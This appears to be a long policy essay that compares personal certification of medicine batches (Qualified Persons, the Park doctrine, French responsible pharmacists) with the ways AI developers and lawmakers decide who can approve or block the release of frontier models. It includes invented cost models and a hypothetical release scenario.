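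Certifying every batch of Indian generics would be a large task, but perhaps a manageable one. In 2024, Indian factories made 61 percent of the more than 187 billion generic pills that US retail and mail pharmacies dispensed, or about 114 billion. If an average batch contained a million pills, an invented round number, QPs would have to certify about 114,000 batches a year. At four batches per working day, that would take about 130 people working full time, though in practice every importer would need its own QP and someone to cover for absences. Testing and storage would probably cost more than the certification itself.

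Wosińska illustrates the cost of testing and certification with a 25 percent increase, which would add about 37 cents to the $1.50 cost of a month's supply of a drug. She does not derive that figure from an estimate of what testing and certification would cost. The increase would be larger for drugs made in small batches.

Companies may also be unable to pass the cost on. Medicaid, public insurance for people on low incomes, makes manufacturers pay back price increases above inflation, and the same limit applies to a discount scheme that about half of US hospitals use. A manufacturer that can't raise its price may stop making the drug, so the proposal could cause some of the shortages that lead regulators to relax the rules. Wosińska acknowledges both problems. She warns that companies will use the threat of shortages to delay the new requirements, and proposes penalties proportional to the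 number of units a company sells.

One of her proposed incentives works against the rest of the design. She suggests that importers who adopt the system early should face fewer and less intrusive FDA inspections. But a QP's fear of signing for a bad batch depends on someone being likely to discover it, and inspections are one of the main ways to discover bad batches.

### The response in Congress

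As Wosińska told the senators, the proposal needs an amendment to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. In the hearing transcript, the Senate Special Committee on Aging's *Bad Medicine* (2026), Senator Andy Kim said he was intrigued and asked how novel the idea was. Wosińska replied that Europe had used it for decades and that US law already makes chief financial officers personally certify their companies' accounts. She also cited the rules for imported food, but these are a weaker precedent because, as her own paper notes, they hold the importer responsible rather than an individual.

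Kim then turned to another witness, Andrew Rechenberg of the Coalition for a Prosperous America, which wants to bring manufacturing back to the United States. Rechenberg welcomed independent batch testing as "an essential first step" and agreed that the ideas were worth exploring. He spoke almost entirely about the tests and hardly mentioned the person who would sign.

Brookings republished the testimony in March 2026 as *When cheap becomes fragile*, but Congress has shown more interest in other remedies. The law firm Akin Gump's survey, *Congress Takes Action on FDA Bills Ahead of August Recess* (2026), describes about ten FDA measures that were advancing that summer. None of the descriptions mentions a certifier or compulsory batch tests. The closest in subject is the CLEAR Labels Act, which would give patients more information about where a medicine came from. *A Clear Watering Down* (Roy,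 2026) reported that lawmakers dropped the Act's requirement for a code identifying the factory before the bill reached a Senate vote. Wosińska had already argued that labels achieve little at a pharmacy counter, where patients can only take the medicine on offer or go without.

The *Secure Drug Supply Chain Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), a Senate bill introduced in July, is meant to strengthen safeguards for imported drugs. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, a service that tracks legislation, it would do so through border refusals, the destruction of dangerous goods and quarterly reports on ingredients. The summary doesn't mention a certifier. The FDA's planned expansion of drug testing wouldn't replace one, because it covers medicines that companies have already released.

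The next real opportunity is probably 2027. The laws that let the FDA collect fees from drug companies expire that September, and Congress often attaches other changes to their renewal.

### A model of the decision to refuse

A small model shows when indispensability would be enough. A certifier believes a batch should stay in quarantine, and her manager wants it shipped. If she signs, there is a probability *p* that the authorities will trace a bad batch to her, at a cost to her of *C*. If she refuses, there is a probability *q* that the company will push her out, at a cost of *D*. If she considers only her own losses, she refuses when

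*p* × *C* > *q* × *D*.

The numbers that follow are invented. Being caught costs her $1,000,000 (*C*), because she loses her licence and most of her remaining career. Losing her job costs her $100,000 (*D*), because she goes some months without pay and then takes a worse job. Since *C* is ten times *D*, she refuses whenever the chance of being caught is more than a tenth of the chance of being pushed out.

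| Case (invented numbers) | Chance of being caught | Expected loss from signing | Chance of losing the job | Expected loss from refusing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to replace | 5% | $50,000 | 10% | $10,000 | Refuses |
| Easy to replace | 5% | $50,000 | 60% | $60,000 | Signs |
| Hard to replace, rare detection | 0.5% | $5,000 | 10% | $10,000 | Signs |
| Easy to replace, duty to report | 5% | $50,000 | 20% | $20,000 | Refuses |
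| Easy to replace, rare detection, duty to report | 0.5% | $5,000 | 20% | $20,000 | Signs |

In the first case, Wosińska's, the company hesitates to lose its QP because it would struggle to find another, so she can refuse to sign. In the second case, the same person with the same licence at stake signs because a contractor could quickly replace her.

Rare detection has the same effect even when the certifier is hard to replace. This is a serious problem for a US version, since detection there is patchy. In September 2024, 42 percent of registered drug factories had gone more than five years without an FDA inspection, according to USC Schaeffer, a health policy centre at the University of Southern California. The centre proposes faster inspections, help from outside assessors and public ratings of factories, all of which would affect *p* without involving the certifier.

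The fourth case assumes that a duty to report makes the company more careful about dismissing her. Once the agency knows about the disagreement, dismissing her would look like retaliation and might prompt an inspection, so the chance of losing her job falls from 60 to 20 percent. But if the report angered managers enough to raise that chance to 80 percent, refusing would cost her $80,000, and she would sign and keep quiet, much as the responsible pharmacist did in the Vepeside case.

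A duty to report has a greater effect on the next certifier. Suppose a certifier refuses to sign, reports the batch and loses her job anyway. Her successor would ordinarily have a 0.5 percent chance of being caught, but now the agency has the batch number and a reason to investigate. If that raises the chance to 30 percent, the successor faces an expected loss of $300,000 for signing, and the company has gained nothing by replacing her predecessor. This is the strongest argument for the French rule, because the rule makes it harder for the company to get someone else to sign.

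It works only if someone reports. In the last case, she signs because she expects to lose more by refusing, which leaves no disagreement to report to the agency.

The same formula applies to the head of a US quality unit, but her *C* is smaller because she has no licence to lose. If being caught cost her $150,000, her expected loss from signing in the first case would be $7,500, less than the $10,000 from refusing. She would sign even though the company could hardly do without her.

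Real certifiers also refuse to sign because they do not want to hurt patients. That reason holds even if they would never be caught, and for many it may outweigh everything else in the table. The model applies to certifiers who give it less weight, or who have persuaded themselves that the batch is probably fine.

### Surveys of Qualified Persons

A good test of the model would be to survey a large sample of QPs about how often a manager had pressed them to certify a batch they doubted, what they did, and what happened to them afterwards. Heads of quality in the United States would answer the same questions. Nobody appears to have published such a survey.

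The closest evidence concerns shortages. In the *European QP Association Survey on the Certification of Batches with GMP Issues*, the association asked nearly 1,800 members whether they would certify a batch when an authority had declared one of the factories involved non-compliant. Of the 413 who replied, 44 percent said they would to avoid a shortage, and 60 percent said they would if the medicine was critical, meaning that patients could suffer severe harm without it and had no suitable alternative. More than 90 percent thought they would have to contact the authorities first.

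The survey suggests that for many QPs, whether they refuse depends on supply, and that they would want the regulator's backing. In a shortage, the regulator may end up making the decision in Europe, much as it does in the United States. The answers do not show QPs giving in to their employers, because the question was hypothetical and concerned patients who might go without treatment. Three-quarters of the members also did not reply, and those who did may have felt more strongly about the subject than the rest.

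Direct evidence of pressure is anecdotal. On the blog of Normec Healthcare, one QP recalls spending hours on batch records and test results, only to be told that the job was "just sign your name". The QP also describes time pressure that leaves no room for uncertainty or questions. Normec sells services to drug makers, so it has its own reasons to publish such a piece, though the complaint is believable.

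British inspectors have worried about pressure on staff before a batch reaches the QP. MHRA Inspectorate's *Too Much Pressure* (2017) tells an illustrative story about Jane, a laboratory analyst nine months out of university. Her situation shows a limit of personal certification. If an analyst like Jane adjusts a result to keep her job, the file looks clean and the QP has no reason to refuse the batch.

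### Why defect and recall figures do not settle it

The US and Europe count different things in their official figures on defects and recalls, so we can't use them to tell whether Europe has fewer. A lower European rate might suggest that certification by a named person keeps more bad medicine off the market.

In the United States, the three-day alert applies only to medicines with an individual approval, which excludes many sold without a prescription. EU manufacturers must report defects that could lead to a recall or an abnormal restriction of supply. They have to judge the possible consequences, so two companies with the same fault may decide differently. National authorities in the EU publish their own recalls, so one faulty batch sold in five countries can appear five times. A single American recall may cover dozens of products.

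Even if everyone counted recalls in the same way, a low number could mean either that few bad batches reached patients or that few people checked for them. Retesting imports and checking more closely after sale are both good practices, but they affect Europe's figures in opposite ways. Retesting lowers the number of recalls because a batch that fails never goes on sale, while closer checking later raises it by finding more bad batches.

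At the Senate hearing, the committee's chairman, Rick Scott, cited a finding that serious adverse events were 54 percent more likely with foreign generics than with American-made ones, and Rechenberg gave the same figure for drugs made in India. Both groups of drugs were on the US market under the same US rules, so while the figure may reflect something about Indian factories, it isn't evidence of whether a QP would have stopped their products.

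Factories that supply both markets offer a better comparison. Importers in the EU know how many batches from such a factory failed the retest or did not get a certificate, and European regulators could ask them for these numbers. If the same factory's batches for the United States went on sale without a similar check, the difference would roughly measure what Europe's extra step achieves.

### Audit partners who sign by name

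Accounting comes closest to a real experiment on this question. Companies pay the auditors who check their accounts, so auditors have the same conflict of interest as a QP. Audit firms traditionally signed reports in their own names, much as a quality unit approves a batch on behalf of the company. Some countries have since required the partner in charge to sign personally.

Britain introduced that rule for financial years beginning on or after 6 April 2008. *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (2013), by Joseph Carcello and Chan Li, compares audits before and after the change. Carcello and Li found a fall in abnormal accruals, which are accounting adjustments that a company's business does not explain and that managers can use to move profit between years. Fewer companies reported earnings that just met a target. Auditors also issued more qualified opinions,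 in which they tell investors that they have reservations about the accounts, and which are about as close as an auditor comes to refusing a certificate. Audit fees also rose.

The result is hard to attribute to the rule alone because the rule took effect during a financial crisis, which gave every auditor reasons to be more careful. Carcello and Li used companies abroad as a comparison, but the crisis affected countries differently.

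The American version requires less. Since 31 January 2017, audit firms have had to report the partner's name to the US audit regulator, which publishes it in a searchable database, but the firm still signs the report. In *What's in a Name?* (2019), Lauren Cunningham, Chan Li and colleagues compared affected audits with several control groups and found no consistent evidence that quality or fees changed in the first year.

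The two findings may differ because signing a report personally changes behaviour in a way that being named in a database does not. Or perhaps American partners already faced lawsuits and inspections, so naming them added little to what they stood to lose. The British improvement may also have come mostly from the crisis. The studies do not show which explanation is right, and both rely on indirect measures because nobody can directly observe how hard an auditor resisted a client.

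If the signature did matter in Britain, the effect might be smaller for a QP. An audit partner who offends one client usually has others and belongs to a firm that can absorb the loss, while a QP with a single employer risks their whole salary. In the model, *D* is larger for the QP, so the same signature adds less resistance. A contract QP with many clients is more like the audit partner, but is also the easiest kind of QP to replace.

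The results are a reason not to create a US QP system in which an importer only has to file a name with the FDA. Wosińska's proposal goes further, since her certifier could lose a credential and the company could not sell without the certificate.

### Scapegoats and untouched executives

Critics of personal certification can object that it gives a company someone to blame. Managers cut the laboratory's budget and set the deadline, and the authorities then punish the QP who signed. In the Vepeside case, the responsible pharmacist received the same two-year ban as the general manager he accused of ordering the fraud.

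The strength of the objection depends on what the signer knew and could have done. That pharmacist knew everything and had the power to refuse, so he was more than a scapegoat. The QPs who certified tablets containing Huahai's valsartan could not have known about the impurity, and punishing them would have been unfair and pointless.

Wosińska would deal with this by limiting liability for people who made good-faith judgements and reasonable efforts. A limit like this is probably necessary to get anyone to apply. But it rewards a QP for knowing less, because the less she has seen, the more easily she can plead good faith. The law would have to treat a failure to ask obvious questions as a lack of reasonable effort, and someone would have to decide afterwards which questions were obvious.

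The objection about executives is harder to answer. Wosińska writes that those who authorise cost cuts at the expense of quality "rarely face personal accountability", yet her proposal adds liability for the QP but not for them. An executive loses a batch if the QP refuses to certify it, but if she certifies it and something goes wrong, she loses her licence and he can point to her certificate.

The two arrangements would work better together than either does alone, because the Park doctrine targets the executive who overrides a QP. A QP who refuses in writing to certify a batch puts her managers on notice. If they then find someone else to sign and the batch turns out to be adulterated, prosecutors have written evidence that the executives ignored a warning, which is one of the factors the FDA considers when it selects cases. Under the present US arrangement, a head of quality can object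 verbally and leave no record.

French law takes another route by placing the certifier among the executives, which helps only when the pharmacist disagrees with the rest of management.

In theory, strict liability should encourage executives to look closely at their factories, because ignorance does not protect them and they may as well find problems and fix them. When guilt depends on knowledge, an executive is safer not asking what goes on in the laboratory, since any answer could become evidence against him. But strict liability has this effect only if prosecutors bring cases.

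Suppose that closer supervision would cost an executive $50,000 of his bonus and reduce the chance of a serious violation by ten percentage points, and that a conviction would cost him $2 million. If prosecutors charged the responsible executive in half of all serious violations, closer supervision would save him an expected $100,000 (0.10 × 0.5 × $2 million), which is more than the bonus he would lose. If they charged the executive in one in a hundred, it would save him an expected $2,000, which is much less than the lost bonus.

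The second figure is probably closer to the truth, because 13 drug and device executives have been prosecuted under the doctrine since 2000. Both the FDA's criteria and the 2025 executive order also let officials consider what an executive knew when they choose cases, which restores some of the incentive not to ask. An executive could reasonably conclude from these documents that it is still safest not to read the laboratory's reports.

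## Who can stop a model release at AI developers today

No law requires an AI developer to have a quality unit or a Qualified Person (QP), so each company decides who may approve a model. The large developers describe their procedures in safety frameworks, which are published policies on the tests and safeguards a model needs before it is used or released. At Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, executives or internal councils decide whether to approve a model, with advice from safety staff.

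| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who recommends? | Internal experts, who draft a risk report | The Safety Advisory Group | Staff who prepare a safety case |
| Who decides? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a person they designate | A "corporate governance" body |
| Who can overrule a decision to release? | Nobody under the framework, though the board and a trust must approve in one special case | The board and its safety committee | Not specified |
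| Does an individual sign a certificate for each model? | No | No | No |
| Who learns that advice was rejected? | The board and the trust, after the decision | The safety committee, and staff who ask for a summary | Not specified, though the company aims to tell governments about some serious risks |

### Anthropic

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, internal experts assess the risks of the company's models and draft a report. Colleagues and usually some trusted outsiders comment on it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans for release. Afterwards they send the decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial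 stake in Anthropic that elects some of its directors.

If one of the experts objected in writing, the directors would therefore see the objection, but only after the two officers had decided.

If the company relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that its model adds little danger because other developers' models already pose similar risks, the board and the trust must explicitly approve the report. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* also describes this extra layer of oversight. A second approval is sensible here because a competitor's release creates commercial pressure. But the two officers who write the case for release are also the first to judge how heavily it relies on this argument.

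The Responsible Scaling Officer is the closest equivalent to a QP at any of the three companies. The officer's duties include approving relevant decisions on developing and deploying models, so a refusal should block a release. However, the policy does not cover what happens if the chief executive disagrees. It sets no qualifications for the post, does not protect the officer from dismissal and does not require the company to tell anyone outside if it replaces the officer. The first two officers, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, were both co-founders. A co-founder can argue with a chief executive more easily than an ordinary employee, but also has a lot of money at stake in the company's success.

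Unlike a QP, who certifies each batch, the officers do not approve each model individually. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months that covers all of its publicly released models. A new model gets its own published risk analysis only if it is significantly more capable than those already analysed.

Earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to keeping risk at an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The company dropped this commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace of development. It now promises to delay a highly capable model in only two situations: when it has a clear lead and has not yet made a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or when all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures and it has not yet matched them. In April, it added a sentence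 clarifying that it remains free to pause in other cases (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic employees can report suspected breaches of the policy, anonymously or by name, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who does not work under that officer. The board gets a quarterly summary of these reports and hears promptly about any substantiated by the company that involve a material safety risk. Anthropic promises to protect people who report and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns publicly. These are the company's own commitments, and its board can change them after consulting the trust.

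### OpenAI

Under the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), a group of internal safety leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews each model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability. The group can recommend release, more testing or stronger safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The chief executive or a designee can accept or reject the advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

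That committee has more power than the framework alone suggests, because it can halt a model's release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. This was one of the commitments OpenAI made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware when it restructured in October 2025. They supervise charities in their states, and therefore the non-profit foundation that controls the company. The committee's chair at the time, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sat on the foundation's board but not on the company's.

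This is the strongest formal power to stop a release at any of the three developers, and it belongs to people who do not run the business. But directors meet only occasionally and rely on staff to report test results, while the Safety Advisory Group, which knows more, can only advise.

OpenAI's framework also allows it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI does not require board approval to relax them, but it promises to confirm that the danger has changed and to announce the adjustment publicly.

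### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, revised in September 2025, requires a safety case when a model reaches a critical capability level. A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. The company makes the model generally available only after "the appropriate corporate governance function" finds the case adequate.

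The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework listed three internal councils as examples of bodies that might review the company's plans. It did not specify who sits on them, whether they vote, or whether the head of the laboratory or of Google can overrule them, so an outsider could not identify the person responsible for a bad decision. Under the framework, Google DeepMind aims to share information with governments if a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. But if the company thought it had dealt with the risk, it would have no reason to tell them, even if some of its safety staff disagreed.

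### What the law requires in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Most of its duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with very large amounts of computing power. These developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report their assessment of catastrophic risks when they release a new model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

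SB 53 gives no official the power to approve or block a model. A developer can comply by writing a permissive framework and following it. But the duty to follow the framework lets the state's attorney general enforce what would otherwise be only a promise.

The duty may not cover the policies described above. Anthropic's scaling policy is voluntary, and the company handles SB 53's requirements in separate compliance documents. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that applies parts of its Preparedness Framework to the Californian and European rules. Some of OpenAI's internal practices go beyond what the law requires. So a company could break a promise in its better-known policy without necessarily breaking the law.

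Under the Act, only the company can be penalized, not its executives. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company that meets the revenue threshold. Nobody has to sign the framework or the risk assessment.

SB 53 protects some whistleblowers. A developer may not retaliate against employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they disclose a violation of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers disclosures to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. If an employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have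 dismissed them anyway.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that California's choices in carrying out SB 53 have consequences elsewhere. New York has already rewritten its own law to resemble SB 53. The version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban.

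From 1 January 2027, New York's amended RAISE Act will require large developers to publish and follow a framework, report safety incidents within 72 hours, and deal with a new office in the state's financial regulator. The attorney general can seek penalties, which again fall on the company, of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* lists whistleblower protection as a feature shared by the state laws on frontier AI. New York's general labour law also protects employees in any role who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

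### What the law requires in the European Union

The EU's AI Act goes further than the state laws because it lets a regulator order a model off the market. Companies that supply the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over the model. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to request documents, test models, and require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

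A company can put its model on sale without the Commission's advance approval, and the Commission must find a reason before it uses these powers.

The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice explains in more detail how a company can comply. The code is voluntary, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed it. A signatory promises to proceed with a model only after it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable, and to send the Commission's AI Office a report that explains why. It also has to allocate responsibility for these risks at several levels:

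- oversight, for example by a committee of the board;
- management of the risks by suitable executives;
- support and monitoring, for example by a chief risk officer;
- assurance, for example by the head of internal audit.

This comes closer than any of the other rules to requiring identifiable people. But the chapter lets the company choose them, sets no professional qualifications and attaches no personal penalty. It also does not require anyone to certify a model in their own name, as EU law requires for every batch of medicine, so only the company is legally responsible for the model.

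The EU's whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of the AI Act. It bars retaliation, and if a worker is treated badly after reporting, the employer must prove that the report was not the reason. Under the code, one sign of a healthy risk culture is that a developer does not retaliate against staff who inform authorities about systemic risks. It is doubtful how much these provisions would help a researcher employed in San Francisco, where many of the relevant decisions are made.

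### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three major frontier AI bills before Congress in early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
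|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests models? | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Must the government approve a release? | No, but it could block dangerous models | Yes | No, but the Commerce Secretary could block it |
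| Binding federal safety standards? | No | Conditions attached to approval | Yes |

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues write that its licensing system would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. This suggests a large American developer may already need the government's agreement in practice to release a model, though no statute requires it. The White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

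The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This is a step towards strict liability, because a company could not avoid liability by showing that nobody meant the model to act as it did. The liability would fall on the company. The sponsors also promise civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The emergency power would apply almost at once, but most of the other provisions would take effect after 18 months, so even a bill signed in January 2027 would not fully apply until July 2028.

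Hashim and colleagues mention no bill that would require developers to have a named official or make executives personally liable. The clearest example of a new office is a government one. The July version of the FRONTIER Act created an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write the rules and license the outside verifiers, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

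That version may have exposed individuals to criminal charges. PolicyRisk's *HR 9925* lists civil penalties of up to $10 million and "criminal exposure" for violating an emergency order, but does not specify whether companies or people would face the charges. If prosecutors could charge people, an executive would risk conviction for releasing a model in defiance of an order, but not for overruling the safety staff before any order existed.

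The bill's whistleblower provisions also changed during the summer. IAPP found whistleblower protections in the earlier draft by Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. The July bill had none, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, although it would have required companies to report serious incidents within 72 hours. Because companies would file these reports only after something had gone wrong, the government would not learn from them that a safety team had advised against a release that has not yet caused harm.

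### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides of the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026).

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

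The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

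Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can share information with an evaluator for good reasons and still break a rule about how to share it, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people who cause it trouble. An outsider can't tell which happened without knowing what the researchers sent, what the rules allowed, and how OpenAI treated other employees who made similar mistakes, none of which is public.

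The case is better evidence about how information reaches outsiders than about who can block a release, because it is not known to have involved a particular release and the three are not known to have had the power to block one. External evaluators depend on employees to explain which tests matter and where the weak points are. Employees who believe they could lose their jobs over a badly worded message will probably say less, whatever OpenAI's reasons were.

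SB 53 might not have helped them, because it protects disclosures to the authorities and to certain people inside the company, and METR is neither. An employee who took the same concern to California's attorney general would have a much stronger claim, provided the concern was about a catastrophic risk or a breach of the Act. The law therefore gives less protection to routine conversations with an evaluator, which might reveal a problem earlier than a formal complaint to the state would.

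### METR and Anthropic's August risk report

The second episode began in August 2026, when Anthropic published a risk report that discussed, among other things, how much AI was speeding up its own research. In a review published in November, the outside evaluator METR found that the report understated the acceleration.

METR had also examined internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up too.

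The estimate matters because Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for it. A model counts as "highly capable" if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due to automated research. The doubling is measured against the fastest extended progress the company has seen without significant help from AI.

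On 10 November, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", rather than on its observations of current models. The company and its evaluator therefore reached similar conclusions but differed on how much had already happened.

Part of that gap may come from measurement. METR's figure covers well-specified tasks, which are easier to automate and score, while the policy refers to overall capabilities. METR also compared recent progress with a period when AI was already helping somewhat, whereas Anthropic's baseline excludes such help. But the threshold is also open to interpretation. Anthropic had revised it twice since February, in April and July, and acknowledges that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". The officers who apply the definition also approve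 releases.

Crossing the threshold does not stop a release, but the next report covering such a model must go to an outside reviewer if the public version omits important information. The trust must approve the reviewer, who sees everything the law allows Anthropic to share and can publish criticisms. Reviewers have 30 days to comment, and the policy does not require Anthropic to wait for their comments before releasing a model.

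METR's review shows that an outsider with access to the data can correct a developer's account of itself within a few months. But readers cannot check much of the correction because they cannot see the redacted evidence. METR also depended on Anthropic's cooperation, and a developer that disliked the result could offer less access next time.

The filing exposed Anthropic's leaders to more personal risk than the August risk report did. US securities law requires a company's top executives and most of its directors to sign a registration statement, and investors can sue them personally if it is materially misleading. Anthropic's leaders therefore had to sign what they told investors about the acceleration, but the company's safety policy did not require anyone to sign the risk report.

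## The pharmaceutical arrangements applied to an AI model release

No country has yet applied these pharmaceutical arrangements to AI, so an invented case has to stand in for evidence.

An AI developer plans to release a model on Tuesday. Its safety framework requires stronger safeguards for any model that can solve at least half of 250 problems that someone building a biological weapon would face. The model solved 100 of them, or 40 percent, in the planned tests. On the Thursday before the release, a tester gives the model clearer instructions and more time, and it solves 120, or 48 percent. With 250 problems, the margin of error is about six percentage points either way, so the model's real ability could be above or below the threshold. The stronger safeguards would take six weeks to build. A competitor launched a similar model that Monday, and several large customers are about to choose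 between the two.

Because this model passed, if only by five problems, someone has to justify holding it back, whereas the batch of tablets that came out at 93.8 percent had failed a test and needed a justification for release.

### From Thursday to Tuesday under four arrangements

Under a rule like section 211.22, the developer's safety department would have written authority to approve or reject every model. The head of safety sees the Thursday result and withholds approval until her staff can explain why the score rose. At OpenAI today, the internal safety group can only advise, and the chief executive can reject its advice. Under this rule, the chief executive would have to replace the head of safety first, which takes longer and looks worse. Her successor may then approve the model because 48 is less than 50. She would have lost her job for refusing, when approving would probably have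 done her no harm. The regulator hears nothing before Tuesday, and finds the file later only if it has inspectors with a right to look. The arrangement also fails if the tester keeps quiet about a result that would spoil the launch, as some analysts did at Intas.

The Park doctrine would leave the release decision with the chief executive but could make him criminally liable for it. The doctrine requires an underlying violation, however, and no US statute defines an AI equivalent of shipping an adulterated medicine. Suppose lawmakers made it a misdemeanour to release a model above its threshold without the required safeguards, and outside researchers later showed that this model could solve 60 percent of the problems. Ordinary criminal law usually requires proof that a defendant acted knowingly or wilfully, and the unpredictability of generative AI arguably shields developers from it, according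 to Just Security. Under a Park-style offence, prosecutors could charge the chief executive without proving that he knew about the Thursday test.

He might plead that nobody could have measured the model's full ability at the time, though the Thursday result would make that harder to believe. He risks up to a year in prison if the penalty matches the one for medicines. But prosecutors use the doctrine so rarely that he may well give that risk little weight compared with a launch worth billions. Nobody has to tell the regulator anything before the release.

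With a Qualified Person (QP), the company cannot release the model until one licensed individual signs, certifying in her own name that the company tested the model and built its safeguards as the framework and the law require. If she signs and the 60 percent result comes out later, she may lose her licence. The regulator learns immediately if the company replaces her unexpectedly, but not if she refuses to sign.

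Strictly speaking, a score of 48 percent complies with the framework, so she could sign truthfully and still have doubts. A European QP must also be satisfied that any investigation has gone far enough, and an AI version of the role would need the same requirement. Another weakness is the small job market. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a US think tank, estimates that there are roughly five frontier labs. A certifier with a reputation for refusing would have about four other employers to try, all competing with one another and with the lab she left.

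A French-style officer would be one of the company's top executives. She could block the release herself, and would have to inform the regulator if the chief executive or the board disputed how she applied a safety rule. If she blocked the model on Thursday evening and the chief executive objected on Friday morning, the regulator would have her letter by Friday afternoon. Under the other arrangements, the regulator would not reliably learn of the dispute before Tuesday. The company could still dismiss her, but her successor would be signing for a model that the regulator already knew about.

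This arrangement fails if she says nothing to the regulator, as the Vepeside pharmacist did, or if she agrees with the chief executive, which is quite likely if she owns a large stake in the company. It also fails if nobody at the regulator reads the letter in time. Lawmakers could instead require her to report any test result within the margin of error of a threshold, whether or not she disagreed with the chief executive. She could then report a result without accusing the chief executive of anything, but the regulator would receive more letters, most of them about harmless models.

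### Specifications, batches, inspectors and licences

A QP can certify a tablet because the marketing authorisation sets numerical limits. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), no major framework for regulating AI by risk defines acceptable risk in numbers or provides a technical method for checking that a system meets such a limit. The paper proposes that an authority set a maximum failure probability and the range of conditions in which it applies. The developer would then show statistically that its system complies. A trial on an automatic emergency braking system for cars produced a certificate that states its scope and when the developer must renew it.

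Braking suits this method because people can agree on what counts as a failure. To show with 95 percent confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 attempts, a developer needs about 30,000 trials without a failure, since 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. A developer could run that many prompts through a language model, but the calculation assumes that the trials resemble real use, and someone who wants a weapon will search for the one prompt that works. The paper lists the governance of general-purpose models among the problems it does not solve.

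Lawmakers can also put the standard in words. In the July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Lori Trahan has since revised, the test is whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest certifiers could disagree about that for almost any powerful model, and a developer can always forecast larger benefits.

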